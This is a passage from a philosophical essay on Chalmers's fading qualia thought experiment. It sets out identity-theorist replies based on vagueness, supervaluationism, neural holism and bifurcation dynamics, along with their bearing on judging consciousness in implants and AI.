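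One argument for assuming that people judge their experience correctly is that nobody could study consciousness otherwise. The assumption is reasonable as a working one, and it requires only the narrow principle, because the people scientists study have neurons. But needing the assumption doesn't make it true, and it still needs to be tested.

The identity theorist's best answer begins with the meaning of words like "bright" and "severe", which people learned to use for experiences that human beings actually have. On the identity theory, those experiences are neural processes, and a severe headache is a process of the kind that Dave is undergoing. Saying that everyone's severe headaches are really mild would be like saying that everyone's tall friends are really short. A creature made of some other material might have experiences more vivid than any of ours. We would then be missing something,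 but we would still be right to call our own experiences vivid by human standards.

Joe's case differs because he applies the old standard to experiences that no longer meet it. An identity theorist can say that one of us would be like Joe only if someone had replaced our neurons, which a surgeon could check. Shoemaker objected that evidence from a brain scan is useless unless we already trust introspection in our own case. The identity theorist does have to trust introspection at first, and uses people's reports to find out which neural processes are experiences. But people usually learn to measure things this way. The makers of the first thermometers had to rely on how hot things felt, and people later used thermometers to show that a metal railing and a wooden one can be at the same temperature although the metal feels colder.

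The answer works less well for lost distinctions. If someone says that two reds look different when they in fact look alike, no choice of standard will make the claim true. The identity theorist has to rely instead on neural processes, and say that two shades look different if they produce different processes of the kind that are experiences. Neurons in the visual system respond differently to different colors, but scientists so far have only a rough idea which of those responses are part of experience. So an identity theorist can't yet rule out that people sometimes claim finer distinctions than they experience.

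The answer also leaves Dave unable to tell by introspection alone that he isn't Joe. If surgeons had operated on him overnight, he would feel just as sure this morning. Many philosophers similarly accept that someone looking at a real barn in good light can know it is a barn, even though they would be equally confident looking at a convincing painted one. On this view, Dave knows that his headache is severe, without first having to prove that nobody has operated on him, because his judgment comes from a severe headache through a process that is reliable in people with neurons. Joe's judgment comes from something else.

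This gives the identity theorist an advantage over a dualist who also believes in fading. The dualist's law connecting brains with experience could have given neurons faint experiences and silicon vivid ones, and no scan would reveal the difference. The identity theorist has no such law, so once we know which processes occur in someone's brain, there is no further fact about their experience for us to be wrong about. This reassurance depends on the identity theory being true, so someone still undecided between that theory and organizational invariance can't use it to rule out that their own experience has faded.

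## Whether the identity theorist needs fading at all, 2024 to 2026

Block and Schwitzgebel try to make Joe's error believable, but an identity theorist might not need their help, because experience could perhaps end during the replacement without anyone having a faded experience. Mogensen argues that partway through, there may be no definite answer to whether the subject is conscious. Others argue that experience could collapse abruptly, although Chalmers thought it bizarre that replacing one neuron should make so much difference.

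### A bronze that turns to gold

Suppose someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. In the end, the statue is gold and there is no longer a bronze. Somewhere in between, it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze, because the meaning of the word doesn't settle how much gold a bronze can contain. But there is definitely never a bronze of anyone other than Aristotle.

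Mogensen uses this comparison to describe the series from Dave to Robot. Let E be the whole of Dave's vivid experience at the basketball game.

1. Early in the series, the subject definitely has E.
2. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether the subject has E, and the subject definitely has no other experience.
3. Late in the series, the subject definitely lacks E and still has no other experience, so the subject is definitely not conscious.

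On one kind of biological theory, nobody in this series sees tepid pink. Evidence suggests that conscious experience involves what the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which widely scattered groups of neurons jointly represent one scene. Dehaene doesn't think the assembly has to consist of neurons, but an identity theorist can add that requirement and say that E is one such pattern of brain activity. An experience of pale pink would be a different pattern. The chips preserve the original pattern exactly, so the subject never moves to another one. Only how clearly the pattern counts as *brain* activity changes, because it is vague whether "brain" applies to silicon, just as it is vague whether "bronze" applies to gold.

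In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel remarks that tepid pink is a poor illustration of fading consciousness, because an experience of pink differs in content from an experience of red but is no less an experience.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Many philosophers think that a vague sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false, which they call a truth-value gap. According to supervaluationism, one theory of such gaps, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Some versions also give sentences a degree of truth, based on how many of these precise meanings make them true.

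Suppose there are only four acceptable meanings of "brain", which allow a brain to contain up to 35, 45, 55 or 65 percent silicon.

| Silicon | Meanings on which the subject has E | "The subject has E" | Degree of truth |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 20% | 4 of 4 | True | 1 |
| 40% | 3 of 4 | Neither | 0.75 |
| 50% (Joe) | 2 of 4 | Neither | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 of 4 | Neither | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0 of 4 | False | 0 |

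The values in the last column fall step by step, but they measure how true it is that the subject has a vivid experience, and no subject has a dim experience.

Joe's error disappears too. On two of the four meanings, he has E and judges it correctly. On the other two, he has no experience, so Chalmers's principle about rational subjects doesn't apply to him, because it covers only conscious subjects. The claim that Joe is a conscious subject who misjudges his experience is therefore false on every meaning, which makes it simply false.

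Experience doesn't vanish at any particular step, either. Any two neighbors in the series differ by one neuron, and at most one of the four limits lies between them, so "the first has E and the second does not" is never true on all four meanings. But on each meaning, *some* replacement ends E, so supervaluationists have to accept the awkward general statement that a single replacement ends it, although this isn't true of any particular replacement.

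Joe will also say, falsely, that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry anyone who already accepts that Robot says the same. Nor does it conflict with anything we have observed, since there are no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness to generalize from. This reply is reasonable, but an identity theorist could defend ordinary fading in much the same way, because nobody has observed people with half-silicon brains. Unlike an indeterminately conscious Joe, though, a Joe with faded experience is definitely conscious and so violates Chalmers's principle as it stands.

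The proposal may seem similar to one Nick Bostrom made in 2006, that Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen points out that Bostrom's proposal doesn't explain what happens at the end of the series. Robot is conscious if the quality survives every reduction in quantity, and experience disappears suddenly if it survives all but the last.

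### Borderline consciousness

All this depends on there being borderline cases of consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there are in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates the conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are in between. The first two options are hard to believe, and he thinks that most people who accept one of them will still have to choose between the last two. Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, so it would be strange if one extra connection between neurons made a system conscious.

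Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find borderline cases of consciousness hard to accept. It seems that Joe is conscious if there is anything at all it is like to be him, however dim, and not conscious if there isn't. Schwitzgebel finds this intuitive too, but thinks the intuition comes from an impossible demand. People try to imagine what a borderline state would be like, when there isn't definitely anything it would be like, so whatever they manage to imagine is a clear case of consciousness. They are like someone who won't believe in shades between green and blue until they see one that matches a sample of definite green.

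This answers the objection, but Schwitzgebel admits that it doesn't give us much idea of what a borderline state is. He could say more if he knew which theory of consciousness was correct, because he could then point to systems that only partly meet its conditions. An identity theorist does have a theory, and half-silicon brains only partly meet its conditions. Mogensen therefore thinks that insisting consciousness must have sharp boundaries comes close to begging the question. If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, and it can be indeterminate whether something is brain activity, we should expect it to be indeterminate whether some things are conscious.

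Borderline cases may not be an extra disadvantage, because someone who accepts ordinary fading probably needs them too. If Joe's experience dims to nothing, it might shrink to the smallest possible amount and then stop. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, comparing that smallest amount to the last cent that separates a person from having no money. He doubts that anything as large and complicated as a brain would produce exactly the minimum amount of consciousness. If he is right, ordinary fading also ends in a stretch where there is no definite answer to whether Joe is conscious.

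### A sentence written ever more faintly

Epistemicists think that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, one particular chip stops Dave's brain from being a brain, and his vivid experience vanishes when the surgeon inserts it. Mogensen argues that even this would be less absurd than it sounds. That argument may also reassure a supervaluationist who is uneasy about the general statement that some replacement ends E.

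He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in pencil, pressing more lightly each time until no one could call the result a sentence. Although the writing gets fainter, each line describes equally bright socks until the marks are no longer a sentence and describe nothing.

Experiences represent things too. Dave's experience may represent a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, though the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. The experience might deteriorate, as the pencil marks do, while what it represents stays the same. The jersey would look bright yellow to each subject in turn, until we reached a subject to whom nothing looked any way at all.

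On this version Joe has a degraded experience, but his mistake about it is small. People who try to examine their experience of a blue sky tend to end up examining the blue of the sky. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to notice an experience itself rather than what it represents. Joe would be astonishingly out of touch only if he were wrong about what his experience represents, and he isn't. He overlooks a kind of difference that the rest of us would probably overlook too.

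The comparison works better for a process that is dying away than for one that another process is taking over. In the replacement series, each chip does the work of the neuron it replaces, which is more like exchanging the graphite for ink, grain by grain. When the graphite is gone, we can still read that the socks are yellow, as easily as before. The identity theorist has to say that only a *pencil* sentence counts. Mogensen allows for this when he notes that something unconscious might come to carry much the same content as the experience did. So the comparison helps explain how a vivid experience could end abruptly if neurons are essential to it, but it doesn't support the claim that they are essential.

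### Replacing only the visual neurons

So far the surgeon could have replaced neurons at random all over the brain. Suppose the surgeon instead replaces only the neurons that encode visual information. If the subject then loses his visual experience but still hears the noise and feels the headache, he is conscious but wrong about his color experience, and Chalmers's argument applies again.

Mogensen denies that the visual experience is gone. He assumes what he calls neural holism, the view that each part of a brain-wide pattern contributes an experience only because it belongs to an overall pattern of brain activity that ties the parts together. Whether the subject sees bright red therefore depends on whether the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and the material of the visual area matters only as part of that whole.

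Suppose visual neurons make up 20 percent of the brain, and "brain" has the same four possible meanings as before. A subject whose visual neurons are replaced with chips is 20 percent silicon, and so definitely has all of E, including the bright red, even though chips do all the visual processing. If the surgeon instead replaces everything except the visual neurons, the subject is 80 percent silicon and experiences nothing, even though those neurons fire exactly as they did in Dave.

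An identity theorist may find the holistic view hard to accept. It implies that chips could take over the activity in area MT+, Block's example, and the person would still experience motion, so long as silicon didn't carry out too much of the brain's processing. In effect, the subject's organization determines which experience the subject has, while the material determines only whether the subject has any. Someone who began by identifying each type of experience with its own type of neural process would be conceding a lot to Chalmers.

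At least the view doesn't imply that people still see after a stroke destroys their visual cortex. Such a stroke removes visual information from their overall pattern of brain activity, whereas the chips in the half-silicon brain still supply it.

The main argument for neural holism starts from phenomenal holism, the view that the parts of a person's total experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. This would explain why the noise, the colors and the headache are parts of one overall experience instead of being separate, like the experiences of three people. If we then identify total experiences with brain-wide patterns, neural holism follows. Mogensen's version is weaker than some because it allows the same headache to continue while the rest of the experience changes. The headache must still belong to some total experience, just as a sound wave can pass from air into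 water but always needs a medium. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to this part of the reply.

Others can reject holism, and the visual case then threatens the identity theorist again. But Mogensen thinks that one of the best reasons for rejecting holism also undermines Chalmers. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme defends a theory on which activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. That activity need not reach the parts of the brain that produce reports, so healthy people might have experiences that they can't introspect. This would weaken Chalmers's principle, although these people would have the opposite of Joe's problem. Mogensen also acknowledges that Chalmers may be able to avoid this difficulty, since the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without assuming that experience is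 local.

Block, the best-known living defender of a biological view, accepts a theory much like Lamme's, so he can't easily use this defense. But he doesn't need it, because he is prepared to accept that Joe is wrong about his own experience.

### A sudden collapse

In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) defend sudden disappearance without appealing to vagueness. They think philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. If someone slowly tilts a tray with a marble resting in a shallow dent, the marble shifts a little within the dent, then rolls away at a certain angle because the dent no longer gives it a place to rest. Mathematicians call such a change in a system's resting states a bifurcation.

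Mogensen reports the equation they use as an illustration:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H is the vividness of a person's experience. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that extends below zero. Vividness stays constant where the right-hand side is zero. One solution is H = 0, which is no experience. Dividing by H gives the others:

L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so H² = ½(1 ± √(1 + 4L))

The plus sign gives a stable, vivid state. When L falls below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative, so the vivid state no longer exists and vividness can settle only at zero.

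To apply this to the replacement series, suppose that L falls evenly from 2 for Dave to −1 for Robot.

| Neurons replaced | L | Stable vividness (H) | Percentage of Dave's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (Dave) | 2 | 1.41 | 100 |
| Half (Joe) | 0.5 | 1.17 | 83 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 1 | 71 |
| Three quarters | −0.25 | 0.71 | 50 |
| More than three quarters | Below −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Dave loses half his vividness before the collapse. The subject who is three quarters silicon has a half-strength experience and judges it to be at full strength, which is the error an identity theorist might have hoped to avoid. If Dave starts nearer the edge, at L = 0, he loses only 29 percent before the collapse, but wherever he starts above the edge, he loses some vividness without noticing.

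The collapse also takes time. As Mogensen points out, H still passes through every value on its way down to zero, and the equation doesn't specify how long that takes in real time. It also implies that the smaller the final step, the slower the fall, because H has hardly any tendency to change just past the edge. If L is 0.01 below the edge, vividness takes about 18 units of time to halve again, and if L is 0.0001 below it, about 164. Replacing one neuron in a hundred billion would lower L by 0.00000000003. If the surgeon stopped there, the same halving would take at least 287,000 units. With a unit of one millisecond, that is nearly five minutes, though random disturbances in a real brain might shorten it. During that time, the subject would be conscious and sure that nothing had changed.

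Mogensen also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and only warn against assuming that it doesn't. In their model, only the stability of a given level of vividness changes abruptly, and stability is arguably not a quantity. The model is therefore no exception to Chalmers's observation that a quantity that depends on a continuous quantity changes continuously. Anyone whose vividness is above zero is conscious, whether or not it is about to fall, so it would be wrong to suggest that people are conscious only while their vividness is at a stable value.

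Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, use a bifurcation to explain the activity across the cortex that accompanies conscious access. But a bifurcation in neural activity can't explain the collapse here, because Joe's chips send the same signals that his neurons would have sent. If Dave's brain has jumped into the active state, Joe's has too. The collapse would have to involve something that depends on the amount of neural tissue but doesn't affect the signals, and it isn't clear what that could be.

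Schwitzgebel objects more generally to comparing the loss of consciousness with freezing. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that it can support a coin, for example. If a sharp change in consciousness brought similar changes, we ought to see them, and if it didn't, consciousness would hardly seem to matter. In the replacement series, nothing else about the subject's behavior or organization changes. Anyone who denies that Robot has experience must accept that experience disappears without such changes, but this is particularly awkward for a theory that uses freezing or rolling marbles to make the loss seem natural.

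### Paying for a way out

The bifurcation model gives an identity theorist more to defend than fading alone does. It requires an unsupported law, it still includes some fading, and the identity theorist still has to explain the subject's error. Its only advantage is that the process ends more sharply.

The choice between vagueness and fading is closer. An identity theorist who accepts fading has to give up Chalmers's principle about rational subjects, but can explain the subject's error with Schwitzgebel's signal model and keep identifying particular experiences with particular local processes. Mogensen's route keeps the principle but requires holism. Mogensen regards holism as the more vulnerable of his two assumptions, because an opponent can reject it without begging the question against biological theories.

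One advantage of Mogensen's view, which he doesn't mention, is that it limits the doubts fading raises about our own experience. If he is right, nobody who is definitely conscious could end up in Joe's position through such a replacement. People might still wonder whether they are definitely conscious, but not whether silicon has reduced their severe pain to a twinge without their noticing.

Neither route makes consciousness any easier to detect. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) examines the view that only living tissue is conscious, even though it has no special way of processing information. Reports and behavior would be the same either way, so a supporter has to infer consciousness from what a system is made of. In the paper's example, a patient with an implant reports seeing things, and a supporter "must always doubt such reports", however reliable the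 patient seems, because the implant isn't biological.

This objection is stronger against fading than against holism. If chips in the visual area weaken visual experience, a doctor has to doubt what the patient says about colors. On the holistic view, a brain with a small implant is still definitely a brain, and the patient's experience is as vivid as it seems. Doubts arise only when so much of the system is silicon that it may no longer count as a brain. A holist can therefore believe nearly every patient a surgeon is likely to treat, although the problem remains for Joe and Robot.

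Some recent defenders of a biological view accept fading outright. In *Position*, a paper on whether it is permissible to unplug a machine that seems sentient, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) hold that experience is fundamental and that only living, self-maintaining systems can be its subjects. They are idealists, not identity theorists, but they also predict that experience would fade during gradual replacement while behavior stayed perfect. They suggest that the fading might feel like depersonalization, with the person's thoughts seeming more and more mechanical or foreign until nothing remains.

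If the person notices this, they have new beliefs, which Chalmers's reply to Searle rules out, and if they don't notice, they are as wrong as Joe. Bekkers and Ciaunica offer what they call a mild analogy with artificial limbs, which often feel unnatural at first. One user compared wearing one to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But that user noticed and described the difference, as expected, because an artificial limb doesn't send the nervous system the signals a living one would.

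Whether an identity theorist needs fading depends on which experience the theorist identifies with which brain activity. A theorist who identifies a person's total experience with a pattern across the whole brain can say that Joe is a borderline case and that no conscious subject makes his mistake. This reply isn't available if the theorist identifies the look of red with activity in one part of the visual cortex, because the surgeon can replace only that part and the person will still be definitely conscious.
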